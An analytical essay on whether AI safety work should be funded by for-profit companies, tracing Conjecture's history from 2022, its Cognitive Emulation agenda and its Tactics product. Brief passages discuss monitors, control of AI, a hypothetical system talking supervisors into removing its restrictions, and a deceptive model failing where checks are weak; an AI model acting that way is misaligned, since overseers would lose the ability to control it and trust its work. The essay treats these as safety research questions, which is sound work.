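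His argument depends on future systems resembling today's. He expects AI that can automate months of expert safety research to come from scaled-up versions of current models, with some breakthroughs in memory and learning. He says his case for products should not convince anyone who doubts that today's safety research will carry over to such systems, and he considers the case less clear for AI far beyond human ability. He picks monitoring as the most promising product but acknowledges that nobody has verified this in practice. A useful check would be to test a monitor improved on customers' failures, without further adjustment, on models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. If it did no better than the version from before the customer work, the claim that such improvements transfer would look doubtful.

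### Whether products spread safety methods

BlueDot Impact's second argument is that a vendor can build a good method into a product and sell it, whereas a nonprofit can publish the method and hope that companies adopt it. The essay compares AI to card payments, where the shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank each handle a transaction and can check it for fraud. A request to an AI system may also pass through several companies' software before and after it reaches the model, and each step is a chance to catch something dangerous.

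This is persuasive for harm that passes through those steps. An outside filter can block a dangerous request from a customer, but it can't protect against a model that a lab is testing or using internally, to which the vendor may have no access. Hobbhahn thinks AI companies remain the most important place for safety work, with other layers as additional protection.

The essay also uses Volvo's three-point seatbelt to show that companies can share safety inventions. The design spread after Volvo let competitors use its patent, which reduced Volvo's own market share, and the essay credits the seatbelt with saving about a million lives. Investors in a young safety company might oppose sharing a patent this way. Volvo also had cars to sell, while a company whose only product is the safety method has much more to lose by giving it away.

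BlueDot Impact answers that secret research is still better than research that would never have happened. This argument holds if the company brings new people and money into the field. But if it hires researchers who would otherwise have published the same work at a nonprofit, the public loses access to that work. BlueDot makes its claim on the condition that this is not the main effect.

### Whether profits pay for more safety work

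Investors have far more money than the donors who support AI safety. BlueDot Impact estimates that venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. It notes that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers spend in a year. Donor money can also disappear suddenly. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022.

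More money could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to do safety research themselves. Hobbhahn expects that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He also suggests that AI safety could become a huge market, much as IT security has grown to about 5–10% of the IT market, though it might stay much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy. These are good reasons for companies to do work that customers want, but they don't show that much of the $190 billion is available for theory or negative results.

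Profits might indirectly fund safety work that has no paying customers. Founders and early employees who become rich can donate, and successful companies can set aside part of their income. Carol points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied much of AI safety's current funding. But a founder who plans to sell a company and then fund the neglected research could easily be too late. A sale may take ten years, and BlueDot Impact itself thinks the world may have less time than that to prepare for transformative AI.

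Carol also compares the benefit of growth with the tax advantage of a charity. At a 37% tax rate, a donor can give a charity about 59% more than they could provide from taxed income. Carol argues that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth "way more". That chance raises the organisation's expected size by 90%, which is better than 59% but not by a wide margin. This gain also depends on safety value growing in proportion to size. If half of the larger company's work went to products with no safety value, the expected gain would fall to 40%, less than the tax advantage.

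In a reply to Carol's essay, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, agreed that founders should consider a for-profit but wanted more attention to the drawbacks. The grantmaker argued that if AI wealth leads to many new donations, this may be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that more money would make grantmakers faster, since fear of funding harmful or poor projects may be the main thing slowing them down. If the donations do arrive and grantmakers do speed up, founders have less reason to rely on investors, especially for work that no customer wants.

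More revenue also doesn't guarantee more safety work inside the company. Hobbhahn describes how a business can get "pulled sideways". A company might sell safety evaluations to AI laboratories, then find that they pay more for tests of what their models can do, or for simulated tasks to train new abilities. Selling those training tasks clearly has the side effect of advancing AI capabilities. A company that finds the laboratories too small a market might start selling other businesses products with no plausible connection to advanced AI.

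One worry is that each step from safety research toward products will be easy to justify. The founders can say that the profitable work will pay for a larger safety team, or that it teaches the company how to build better monitors, and sometimes they will be right. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives OpenAI as the critics' main example of where such decisions lead, because it began as a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm in 2019 and by 2024 had dropped "safely" from its stated mission. One company's history can't establish that this always happens, but it does suggest that founders should write down which products they would refuse to build before they have anything to gain from changing their minds.

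### When safer products speed up deployment

Good safety products may also lead businesses to use more AI. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, so it expects 20 incidents. A monitoring tool halves the risk for each agent, and the company, now more confident, expands to 3,000 agents. It may be very happy with the product, even though it should now expect 30 incidents a year and total harm has risen by half.

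A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argued that the same link between safety and deployment is an advantage, because better control makes AI more valuable and so gives businesses a reason to invest in alignment. That may well be right, and everyone could be better off if the extra deployment replaces more dangerous systems. The worry is greatest where unreliability is one of the few things slowing the spread of powerful AI. There, a tool that removes the frequent, visible errors could lead to wider use of systems whose rare failures nobody has learned to prevent.

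The strength of the objection that safety products speed up AI deployment depends on what is holding deployment back. A monitoring tool could change businesses' plans a lot if they are waiting for AI to make fewer embarrassing mistakes, but not much if they are waiting mainly for lower prices. The objection is therefore stronger against tools that make agents dependable enough to work unsupervised than against tools that prevent the theft of a model. Competition and national security also drive AI development, and would do so without any safety products.

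### Whether law can create buyers

*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies rarely improve safety for ethical reasons and usually act when harm becomes expensive. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which the essay says produced 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women. xAI restricted image generation after California's attorney general opened an investigation. According to the essay, AI safety will develop as cybersecurity did, with fines and lawsuits making protection a normal business expense.

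These cases show that legal pressure can produce action after visible harm, but that pressure relied on there being victims and a company that officials could identify as responsible. Liability gives a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe it would not survive, because it cannot pay more than it has. Even if courts held the $10 billion company in the earlier example liable for the full $1 trillion, it would still gain only $1 million from the deception research.

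A duty to act before any harm occurs, such as the audit duty in Illinois's SB 315, avoids this problem. A developer that must be audited has to find an auditor even if it sees no commercial benefit, so the law creates a customer for evaluations and for the tools auditors use. BlueDot Impact argues that governments can more easily require a safety measure once companies can buy it, so a startup may help make regulation practical.

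A developer and the public may want different things from a safety audit. Suppose one auditor charges $1 million and is likely to find a problem that would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. Another charges $2 million and seldom finds anything. The developer has a strong incentive to hire the more expensive auditor. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by having a regulator choose the auditor, paying auditors from a common fund, or holding auditors responsible for negligent work.

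California's AB 1405 addresses the supply of auditors through a public registry, which could help buyers find auditors and make misconduct easier to trace. But without a separate requirement to commission audits, the registry gives nobody a new reason to buy one, so it complements a law like SB 315 but can't replace it.

Demand for safety work depends as much on what auditors must check as on whether audits are required. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, developers will buy reviews of their documents and records. A rule that requires tests for deception would create more demand for technical safety work. Even then, auditors might keep using the same accepted test long after models had learned to pass it, unless the law or the regulator rewarded better ones. Research into better tests would remain partly a public good, since every auditor could use the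 results.

Donors could create demand for some of the safety work that businesses won't buy and audit laws don't require. In the discussion under Carol's essay, a member of Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, suggested that large philanthropic organisations act as the final buyers of safety research. They would offer prizes or pay for good work once it was finished, much as an advance market commitment promises to buy a vaccine that doesn't yet exist. Private investors could then fund the research in the hope of a share of the reward. Alignment theory would be harder to evaluate than a vaccine, whose buyer can specify how well it has to work in a clinical trial. The philanthropic buyers would have to decide how much a result had reduced the risk from future AI, which the Manifund member acknowledged would take teams of skilled grantmakers and careful judgment.

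## Conjecture from launch to its first products, 2022 to 2023

When Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022, they had investors, a research agenda and a plan to sell products, but they did not yet know what those products would be. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers that built large language models (AI models that learn to continue text) and released them for anyone to use. Alfour had run a firm that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

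Conjecture named seven of its investors at launch: Nat Friedman, former head of the software platform GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, co-founder of Tezos; Daniel Gross, a startup investor; Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. People who invest their own money don't have to wind up a fund after ten years and can accept a lower return for a cause they like, so Conjecture's first backers may have been more patient than a typical venture fund.

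The venture firm Plural also invested, through its partner Ian Hogarth. Plural made a commercial case for the investment, arguing that people would rather use safer and better aligned models, other things being equal, so alignment was likely to become a key feature of advanced AI.

Sources disagree about when Conjecture began. In a retrospective, Conjecture (2022) dated its founding to March 2022, with three founders and five early employees, and the EA Forum's entry on the company also gives 2022. Anonymous critics writing in June 2023 put the founding in late 2021, with a team of four. The founders may have worked together for some months before they counted the company as started, since Leahy said in April 2022 that it had been "in the making" for close to a year.

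The launch post set out three research directions. One was to treat language models as simulators, since a model that can continue any text can write like a careful doctor or a con artist. Conjecture thought this a better starting point than treating the model as an agent with its own goal. Another was interpretability, especially methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, including reviving ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon. Adam Shimi, an early employee, would also run an incubator for newcomers with their own research ideas.

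Of these, only interpretability had an obvious buyer. Conjecture considered selling interpretability tools, access to its models and complete subscription software, but had not committed to any of them.

### Leahy's case for venture money

The day after the launch, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022) invited questions from other alignment researchers, and Leahy answered most of them over the weekend. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked why Conjecture needed products. He wrote that donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money, while products take a lot of work and profitable ones could speed up the race to build powerful AI.

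Leahy replied that grantmakers had set more hurdles and attached more conditions than the venture investors he had met. Conjecture wanted at least $10 million as soon as possible. Grantmakers were generally not interested in giving that much, especially to an unproven team with unusual ideas. The Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, did not yet exist when the founders were starting out. Leahy called this a judgement about the market at the time. Conjecture might have taken another route if he had expected advanced AI to take longer, or if investors had demanded more.

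His account is plausible, but he was describing investors at the end of a boom. Down rounds peaked the following year, according to Carta. Conjecture's next round would probably be harder to raise, whatever its first investors were like.

Leahy said Conjecture would sell software as a service built on its internal models. He said this would take little away from alignment research, because teams largely independent of the machine-learning engineers could build the software. Another participant, Chris Leong, asked what percentage of staff would work on products and what percentage on safety. Leahy gave no figure and repeated that the two would not compete.

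Both teams would still spend the same cash, however, so Conjecture's plan relied on the products earning back more than they cost. The separation was also incomplete. Conjecture trained its own large models, and products were one of the three reasons Leahy gave for doing so. (The others were that researchers could run controlled experiments on them, and that some behaviour might appear only in models close to the state of the art.)

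Leahy said Conjecture didn't need to join the race to build more powerful models. He thought existing models had so many unexplored uses that a company could do well by testing product ideas quickly.

He also said that if FTX and the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy contracted Conjecture to do $200 million of alignment work a year, "this would of course change our strategy". So he wanted products mainly for the money, unlike the supporters of for-profit safety work who think that customers improve the research. But $200 million was about three times what the Future Fund was giving per year to all AI safety projects combined, so the remark doesn't show what Conjecture would have done with a grant of $10 million a year.

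The figure does fit the founders' ambitions. Leahy hoped that within five years Conjecture could use a billion dollars to fund many teams of three to ten people, each working on a different approach to alignment.

When Evan R. Murphy, another participant in adamShimi's session, asked how soon investors would require a profit, Leahy said they wanted progress more than profitability. He thought that, with AI changing so fast, they would see little sense in Conjecture committing to one product so early. Conjecture would spend its first few months on models and infrastructure, then build several prototypes and develop the ones people liked. Leahy expected this to be easy, with economic opportunities "falling from the sky like candy". Although the investors did not appear to be pressing for profit, the founders had already scheduled their first prototypes for later that year.

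### What Conjecture thought of its first eight months

On 23 November 2022, after eight months of work, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) judged in the retrospective *Conjecture* that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem", and criticised nearly every line of its research.

The interpretability team worked on polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron in a network to respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This means a researcher can't tell from the neuron's activity what the network has detected. In a September paper, the team proposed studying polytopes instead of neurons. Polytopes are regions within which the network behaves like a simple linear function, and the team found less mixing of meanings in them than in neurons. But Conjecture concluded in its retrospective that the finding was still of negligible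 practical use, and that the team had spent too long polishing the paper.

The work on simulators was popular and probably sharpened some readers' intuitions, but more experienced researchers did not find it helpful. Conjecture regretted spending months on one main post. The philosophical work helped explain why alignment is hard but did not make it easier.

Shimi's incubator, Refine, had given its five participants a better grounding in the field but had not produced the radically different research agendas it was meant to find. Conjecture said it would not run the programme again in the foreseeable future. Leahy had promised in April that Refine had nothing to do with the company's for-profit work. Its closure coincided with the start of product development, but Conjecture said it ended the programme because it had missed its goal.

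Conjecture expected advanced AI soon, so it judged itself by whether its results obviously worked. Few alignment groups could have met that standard in eight months. Alex Flint, a commenter on the retrospective, wrote that alignment research had historically been a long, slow slog, and asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in its two-week research sprints. The founders had moved to shorter projects because they thought the long ones had taught them too little. The change made it easier to drop bad ideas, but possibly also good ones that needed two years.

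Conjecture was still doing interpretability research when the retrospective appeared. Leahy and colleagues reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six and was writing up several results. They were also drafting a new agenda that would combine interpretability, the study of language models, philosophy and tools for researchers.

They still thought that pursuing many approaches gave the best chance of success, but they planned to concentrate on a single agenda because their funding was limited. This is direct evidence that a shortage of money narrowed Conjecture's research, although it doesn't show that money determined which research survived.

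### The search for donors

Conjecture had spent much of 2022 seeking money from the established funders of alignment research, the kind of funder Leahy had found too demanding in April. According to Leahy and colleagues, giving these funders priority took far more of senior staff's time than expected. They also said that for a few months Conjecture put too much effort into making its research easy for those funders to follow, which slowed the work.

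The hope of a grant from the Future Fund may explain why Conjecture's staff changed their approach. Leahy had noted in April that donors seemed to be growing more willing to make large grants. Conjecture later said that in August 2022 it had discussed its plans with the Future Fund's team and about 15 regrantors, people whom the fund had asked to recommend grants. If so, donors influenced Conjecture's research without meaning to, and without having to ask it to change its topics.

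The June 2023 critics wrote that, during the same months, Conjecture had tried to raise a Series B from investors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of AI safety's funding. They said the round largely failed and Conjecture turned back to venture capital. The retrospective doesn't mention a failed round, but it does say that donors lacked the capacity to support ambitious plans, and that Conjecture should have built products earlier and tried harder to raise venture money.

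Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $457,380 for Conjecture to host a London extension of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. The grant paid for office space and operations, not for Conjecture's own research. Conjecture regarded such support for the field as one of its successes that year.

### FTX and Lemma Labs

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, twelve days before the retrospective appeared. Bankman-Fried had invested in Conjecture and his fortune funded the Future Fund, so the collapse removed a possible source of both new investment and grants. The retrospective refers only to "recent events" and says alignment funding was heavily constrained even before them.

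Conjecture's move to products probably began before FTX collapsed. By 23 November, twelve days after the collapse, Conjecture had begun to build a product team and had some early demonstrations, which would have been fast if it had started only after the collapse. Prototypes had also been part of its plan since April. FTX's failure made it less likely that a large donor would give Conjecture a reason to abandon that plan.

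Conjecture was setting up the product work under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. The team would use the company's infrastructure, build many demonstrations quickly and use feedback from outside testers to decide which ones to develop. In the retrospective, Conjecture said that this would not take resources from research, and repeated an earlier commitment not to build models beyond the state of the art in order to have products. The commitment did not limit how many people could work on products or what share of the budget they could spend.

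In *Conjecture Second Hiring Round*, a job advert posted the same day, the company said it was building AI products so that it could keep funding research at scale, and would soon offer them more widely. It had at least nine vacancies, including for research engineers, a head of security and non-technical staff, so it was not hiring only for products.

Ben Pace, who had met the Conjecture team in California, commented on the retrospective that publishing products sounded like it could be "the beginning of the end". He thought a product might take three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that the company would have lost its focus on alignment by then. He suggested finding a small market that would bring in just enough to fund the research. That might have protected the research, but it would not have suited venture investors. Pace said he did not know what he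 would do in Conjecture's place if rich donors would not fund it. He also said the team was much more competent and focused on alignment than he had expected.

### Verbalize and the new research agenda

Conjecture released its first product, a subscription speech-to-text service called Verbalize, in early 2023. The June 2023 critics found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They did not think it had succeeded commercially yet, and attributed this to its recent release. They described it as a consumer product, whereas the job board Otta reported that Conjecture was developing several products for businesses. Both could be right, since the company had planned to test a number of ideas.

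Conjecture was unlikely to learn much about alignment from Verbalize. Customers of a transcription service complain about misheard words, and fixing those does not help detect a deceptive model. Verbalize's value to the research therefore depended on its profits. If a subscriber paid $20 a month and each employee cost $250,000 a year, Conjecture would need more than 1,000 subscribers to pay for one employee and about 7,300 to pay for a product team of seven. Even ignoring the cost of running the service, only subscribers beyond that number would help fund research.

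Conjecture announced a larger change on 25 February 2023, when *Cognitive Emulation* introduced CoEm, a plan to build AI from bounded steps that resemble human reasoning, as the company's new primary safety proposal and research direction. Conjecture aimed to build systems whose limits people could predict, as a step towards a full solution to alignment. It withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Three months earlier, it had been drafting an agenda that included both interpretability and the study of language models.

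Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* disagreed about whether the change was an improvement. One wrote that a small organisation contributes most through work that others can use, such as Conjecture's research on interpretability and simulators. This reader thought CoEm would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful, and said the announcement had "massively" lowered their expectations of the company. Another replied that the proposal was better for being very different from other approaches, since nobody knows how to align advanced AI.

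According to the June 2023 critics, the two researchers who wrote the simulators work under the shared name janus left Conjecture in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the move to CoEm. They included Lee Sharkey, who had contributed to the polytope paper and led a project on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a network's mixed signals into parts that are easier to interpret.

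The order of events suggests that the new agenda drove some of the interpretability researchers away, but the critics did not say why they left or how many did. The researchers who did the simulators work left before Conjecture announced CoEm, so they may have had other reasons. The departures made the change harder to reverse, because rebuilding a research team may take a year, much longer than changing an agenda.

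A researcher who defended Conjecture in the discussion of the critique said that the sparse autoencoder project and another short study, both of which the company had left behind, had led several independent researchers to change direction. This account is more favorable than the company's own harsh verdict on its first eight months, though the defender also thought that other groups had produced more influential work.

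Conjecture was also putting more effort into coordinating AI developers, which would not earn it money. Its founders had at first doubted that they could do much about coordination, but by November 2022 they were working on it directly. In December, Alfour debated the main disagreements about alignment with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, as part of a series of discussions with other organisations. The critics reported that Leahy was also spending a lot of time talking to British policymakers and to researchers at large AI companies.

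### Staff and money by mid-2023

Critics writing in June 2023 counted at least 22 Conjecture staff from LinkedIn profiles and estimated that about a third of the team worked on products. That would be about seven people, leaving about 15 in other roles. Conjecture had eight staff in total in March 2022, so its non-product staff had probably grown even as the product team formed.

Not all of those 15 were researchers. The researcher who defended Conjecture understood that only about eight people had worked on its published research, not all of them full-time. If both estimates are roughly right, the product team was nearly as large as the group behind the public research. The headcount is uncertain, because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and Otta listed the company with one to 20 employees.

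Estimates of how much Conjecture raised differ more. The critics wrote that it had raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and knew of no later round. The job board Otta lists two seed rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022. The lower figure looks more likely, because Otta could easily have recorded the same money twice, and a second $10 million in October would be surprising when Conjecture complained of limited funding a month later. Conjecture read a draft of the critique and did not correct the figure in its reply, but it had declined to answer the critics point by point.

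The difference affects how much pressure the company was under. This estimate again assumes that each employee cost $250,000 a year, and that Conjecture averaged 15 staff in the year after February 2022 and had 22 after that. Ignoring revenue and computing costs, it would have spent $3.75 million in the first year and $5.5 million a year from then on. If it started with $10 million, it would have had about 14 months of cash left in February 2023. If it needed six months to raise money and wanted six months in reserve, it would have had to start pitching by April, soon after releasing Verbalize. With $20 million, it would have had nearly three years of cash left and could have waited until early 2025.

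The critics believed that Conjecture's growth had slowed in 2023 because it could not raise enough money to expand, and that venture investors owned about a third of the company. If those investors had paid $10 million for their third, they had valued Conjecture at about $30 million. For them to make ten times their money, it would have to be worth about $300 million, even if it never issued another share. A transcription service that competed with free models was unlikely to make the company worth that much, so it still needed a product with a much larger market.

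### The four signs at three dates

| | April 2022 | November 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Eight people in March; product work to start within months | First product team; at least nine vacancies across the company | At least 22, about a third on products, by the critics' estimate |
| Publications | Regular posts planned, but research private by default | Papers and posts on all three research directions; faster, rougher posts promised | An outline of CoEm with few technical details |
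| Stated goal | Scale alignment research | Solve alignment together with others in the field | Build AI systems with predictable limits, as a step towards alignment |
| Money | Investors, with products to follow | Investors, after months spent courting donors | Mostly investors, with a first product on sale |

In November 2022 there was still little evidence that Conjecture had changed its agenda. It had a new product team, but it had promised one at launch, and its researchers were still working on the original topics. By June 2023 its staffing, publications and stated goal had all changed. Its funding had changed least, because Verbalize had only just gone on sale and investors were still paying for nearly everything.

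In June 2023 it was too early to tell whether the shift would last, since CoEm was less than four months old. In February 2024 Conjecture reported that it was still working on CoEm and had its first enterprise customers. The founders had said publicly in April 2022 to expect products, but gave no hint that within a year they would replace the research agenda those products were supposed to fund.

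## Cognitive Emulation as a safety proposal and as a product for businesses

In its February 2023 proposal, Conjecture called AI systems "Magical" if one large network turns a request into an answer and nobody can fully follow what happens in between. A Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) system would instead have a separate, understandable part for each step of the reasoning.

Conjecture hoped that human-like reasoning would come with human-like limits. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an online explainer, gives the example of a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". An ordinary chess program examines millions of positions and may pick a move that no grandmaster can explain. A CoEm would consider a few promising moves and could record why it rejected the others. Since people know roughly what a strong human player can do, they could predict what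 the system could do.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) turned the idea into design rules. Conjecture would build a library of "macros", small programs that each do something a person could do, and use language models sparingly inside them. A person would stay involved, so no AI agent would act alone. The developers would write out the reasoning themselves instead of training a system to act from start to finish, because such training can produce goals that nobody understands. Conjecture said it intended these systems to be less powerful than a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

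If CoEm worked, developers would always know what their system could do. The main danger would come from people misusing AI rather than from AI pursuing its own goals, since a system that does exactly what its user asks would also follow a fraudster's instructions.

In *2 Years*, a post for Conjecture's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) called the problem that CoEm addresses "control", meaning how to build AI that does what people tell it and nothing more. He reserved "alignment" for the "monumentally harder" problem of building AI that wants what people want, which he said nobody had solved. Control still counts as alignment research in the broader sense, so Conjecture had not left the field, but success with CoEm would not solve the harder problem.

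### Whether human-like steps would keep a system within bounds

Readers of Conjecture's proposal doubted that even the narrower goal was achievable. One pointed out that developers could run many copies of a CoEm at high speed. If a system reasoned like a competent engineer but worked 100 times faster, 1,000 copies could do about 400 years of one engineer's work in a day. A person could understand any one step and still not know what the whole group could do.

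Another reader noted that nobody knows the upper limits of human thinking. A system with human-like skills might, for example, talk its supervisors into removing its restrictions. Before anybody built a CoEm, this reader wanted ways to make it accept correction.

A third reader argued that a system with many parts is not automatically easier to understand than a single network, so developers would have to show that each design is. The reader also thought people were a poor model to copy, since human minds are hard to interpret and easy to mislead. Someone else replied that developers would have big advantages over a psychologist, because they could read and edit every part of a CoEm, wipe its memory and rerun the same test thousands of times.

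That reply is convincing for ordinary software but weaker for a language model inside a CoEm, because developers can read all the model's numbers without knowing what they mean. Conjecture withheld the technical details that might have resolved this question, and one commenter thought the published version sounded more like a wish than a research agenda.

### One invoice, one prompt or ten steps

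In February 2024 Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "all in on CoEm". He described CoEms as hybrids of language models and ordinary software, which would do basic thinking operations with perfect accuracy and combine them into larger tasks. A CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, he wrote, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order, every time. He called it "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He did not name the company's first enterprise customers or say what they were paying.

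The difference would matter in an office task such as checking a supplier's invoice. A clerk gives a language model the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record in a single prompt, and asks whether to pay. The model outputs "yes", perhaps with reasons, though these may not reflect how it reached the answer. If it missed a changed bank account, the company may find out only after paying a criminal.

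A chain of inspected steps might look like this:

1. A model reads the supplier's name, invoice number, items and prices.
2. Software finds the matching purchase order.
3. A model matches the items on the invoice to those on the order.
4. Software compares the quantities with the delivery record.
5. Software adds up the prices and tax.
6. Software looks for an earlier invoice with the same number.
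7. Software compares the bank account with the one on file.
8. A model reads any notes, such as a promised discount.
9. Software applies the discount and compares the total with the spending limit.
10. Software approves the payment or sends the invoice to a clerk.

The clerk can inspect the result of each step and, if a payment goes wrong, find where the error began. But each step the model does adds a chance of error. If a model did all ten steps, with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a fully correct invoice would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If ordinary software did seven of the steps without mistakes and the model did the other three, the chance would rise to 0.99³, or about 97%.

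Checks improve accuracy further. If a check after each model step catches nine in ten errors and a clerk corrects those, each step ends up right 99.9% of the time.

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten model steps | 96 wrong invoices per 1,000 | 10 wrong |
| Three model steps, seven software steps | 30 wrong | 3 wrong |

The checks also create work for the clerk. If they wrongly flag 1% of correct results, the clerk has to look into about 190 queries per 1,000 invoices when the model handles ten steps, and about 57 when it handles three. Leaving as little as possible to the model therefore reduces labour as well as errors, which is a good argument for the hybrid design.

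The chain's clearer advantage over a single prompt is that people can find and fix its mistakes. It isn't necessarily more accurate, since a strong model might get 98% of invoices right with a single prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently of the steps. If the same model does the work and the checking, it may misread an unusual invoice twice. Suppose half of all errors come from misunderstandings that also affect the check, so that it catches 45% of errors instead of 90%. The version with ten model steps would then get about 54 invoices in 1,000 wrong instead of 10. A fraudster could do more damage by looking for an invoice that gets past both the step and its check. The assumption would be least accurate for a model trying to deceive its supervisors, because it could choose to fail where the checks were weak.

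Leahy claimed much more than 99.9% reliability. He wrote that if a CoEm can do a task once, it can do it any number of times without fault. Ordinary software comes close to this for arithmetic. For a model that reads invoices, testers would have to run about 30,000 representative examples without a failure to be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Leahy's post gave no test results.

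### The 2024 roadmap

Conjecture's plan became more detailed in December 2024, when *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) proposed treating AI as a software problem. It used the term "cognitive software" for programs that do tasks a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but no programmer could write as ordinary code.

Leahy and Alfour compared AI development to an online story by a former Oracle employee. According to the story, nobody understood the code of Oracle's database, so programmers had to run millions of tests after every small change. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle could at least test small pieces of its code separately. Developers of a neural network can't do that, and fixing one fault often causes another.

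Their roadmap had five phases:

1. Build a platform, called Tactics, for writing and running AI programs.
2. Develop a programming language designed for such programs.
3. Combine many simple programs without losing track of what the whole system can do.
4. Teach models new knowledge piece by piece, and check what they learn from it.
5. Write programs that emulate human thinking, which is CoEm.

Ten months after Leahy announced that Conjecture was all in on CoEm, CoEm was the last phase of the company's plan, and he and Alfour introduced it as speculation. They said that Conjecture had already done a fair amount of work on the fourth and fifth phases, and that the real order would be less tidy. But the product it was offering belonged to the first phase.

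A programmer could use Tactics to create an AI program in a single line. Leahy and Alfour's example asks a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. Tactics would put the program online with a database, user accounts and security already in place, and let the programmer switch between models from different providers. The founders said Conjecture's researchers had lost more time to poor infrastructure than to a lack of ideas, so the tool probably had some value for research. It was also useful for projects unrelated to safety. In the same month, Conjecture published two tutorials on using Tactics to build games, one text-based and the other a copy of the web game Infinite Craft, in which players combine elements to make new ones.

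The programming language, CTAC, was more relevant to control. It was inspired by Ltac, a language that mathematicians and programmers use with the proof-checking software Coq. Ltac has a command that tries a step and undoes it if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI programs, including one that would check the most recent steps and pause the program for a person to review if something seemed wrong. Such a command could stop a suspicious payment before it went through. But they described CTAC as an early proof of concept, and they still hoped to build the pause command.

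Most of the safety case depended on the later phases. For the third phase, Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played the game Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them for harder tasks. People could read those programs, so developers could restrict what such a system learned. The founders warned that without restrictions, a version that could use a keyboard and mouse would have no limit on what it might learn. Voyager also showed how quickly a readable system gets messy. Along with sensible programs for making a chest and mining coal, it wrote one for safely catching exactly five fish. With thousands of such programs, a reviewer could understand each one and still not know what they could do together.

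The fourth phase dealt with the models themselves. Leahy and Alfour imagined an "empty" language model that would first learn patterns but no facts. Its developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model concluded from each and undo any change that went wrong. They said Conjecture couldn't afford to build one, so its researchers were instead fine-tuning existing models (training them further on selected examples) and trying to predict what the models would learn. The founders called this work highly speculative but reported significant progress.

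Fine-tuning an existing model leaves a serious gap in the plan. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that developers who do this can't know everything that is already in the model. Every step that uses such a model therefore contains a part with unknown abilities, which CoEm was supposed to avoid.

### What Tactics contributes to a bound

Conjecture's product page, *Tactics*, describes the tool as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and says customers can review every step of a process. The table compares the documented features with what would be needed to reliably bound a highly capable system.

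| A bound would require | Tactics and CTAC, as documented | Unbuilt or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what each model can do | A choice of existing models | Empty models, and reliable predictions of what fine-tuning teaches |
| Having all the important reasoning in the visible steps | Readable programs and step-by-step review | Whether a model reasons towards something else within a step |
| Keeping the limits when programmers combine many programs | Each program runs as a separate service | Whether a large collection stays understandable |
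| Giving people time to notice a problem and intervene | Step-by-step review; pause command planned | Whether reviewers catch rare or deliberate failures |
| Resisting people or models that try to get around the limits | Logins and secure access | Results under attack, or with a model trained to deceive |

None of the documented features of Tactics stops a programmer from putting a whole job into one step. A reviewer could easily read a one-line program that asks the strongest available model to manage a company's accounts, but would learn almost nothing about how the model did it. Any limit on the system therefore comes mainly from the programmer's choices.

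The tool could still contribute modestly to safety. If it makes small, readable steps easier to write than one enormous prompt, more businesses may build systems that their staff can inspect. Conjecture could also have learned from customers which kinds of steps break and which reviews people skip. But neither benefit comes close to bounding an AI more capable than its reviewers, and Leahy and Alfour offered no experiment connecting the product to that goal. Researchers could test for a connection by training models to sabotage their work, then putting one into a step of a Tactics program and another into a single-prompt version of the same task. If reviewers caught the sabotage no more often in the Tactics program, its visible steps would do little for safety.

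### Competing with stronger models

A bounded system gives up some ability by design, so customers may prefer a rival's stronger model. Readers raised this as soon as Conjecture published the proposal. One asked whether CoEm could compete with models trained end to end and, if not, whether the company was counting on lawmakers to ban those models. Another thought Conjecture should have started seven years earlier. A third expected CoEm to be harder to build than any other human-level AI, because it resembled approaches that had failed before large neural networks succeeded. Someone defended the company by citing the human genome project, where a competitor with a different technology started nearly seven years late and finished at about the same time.

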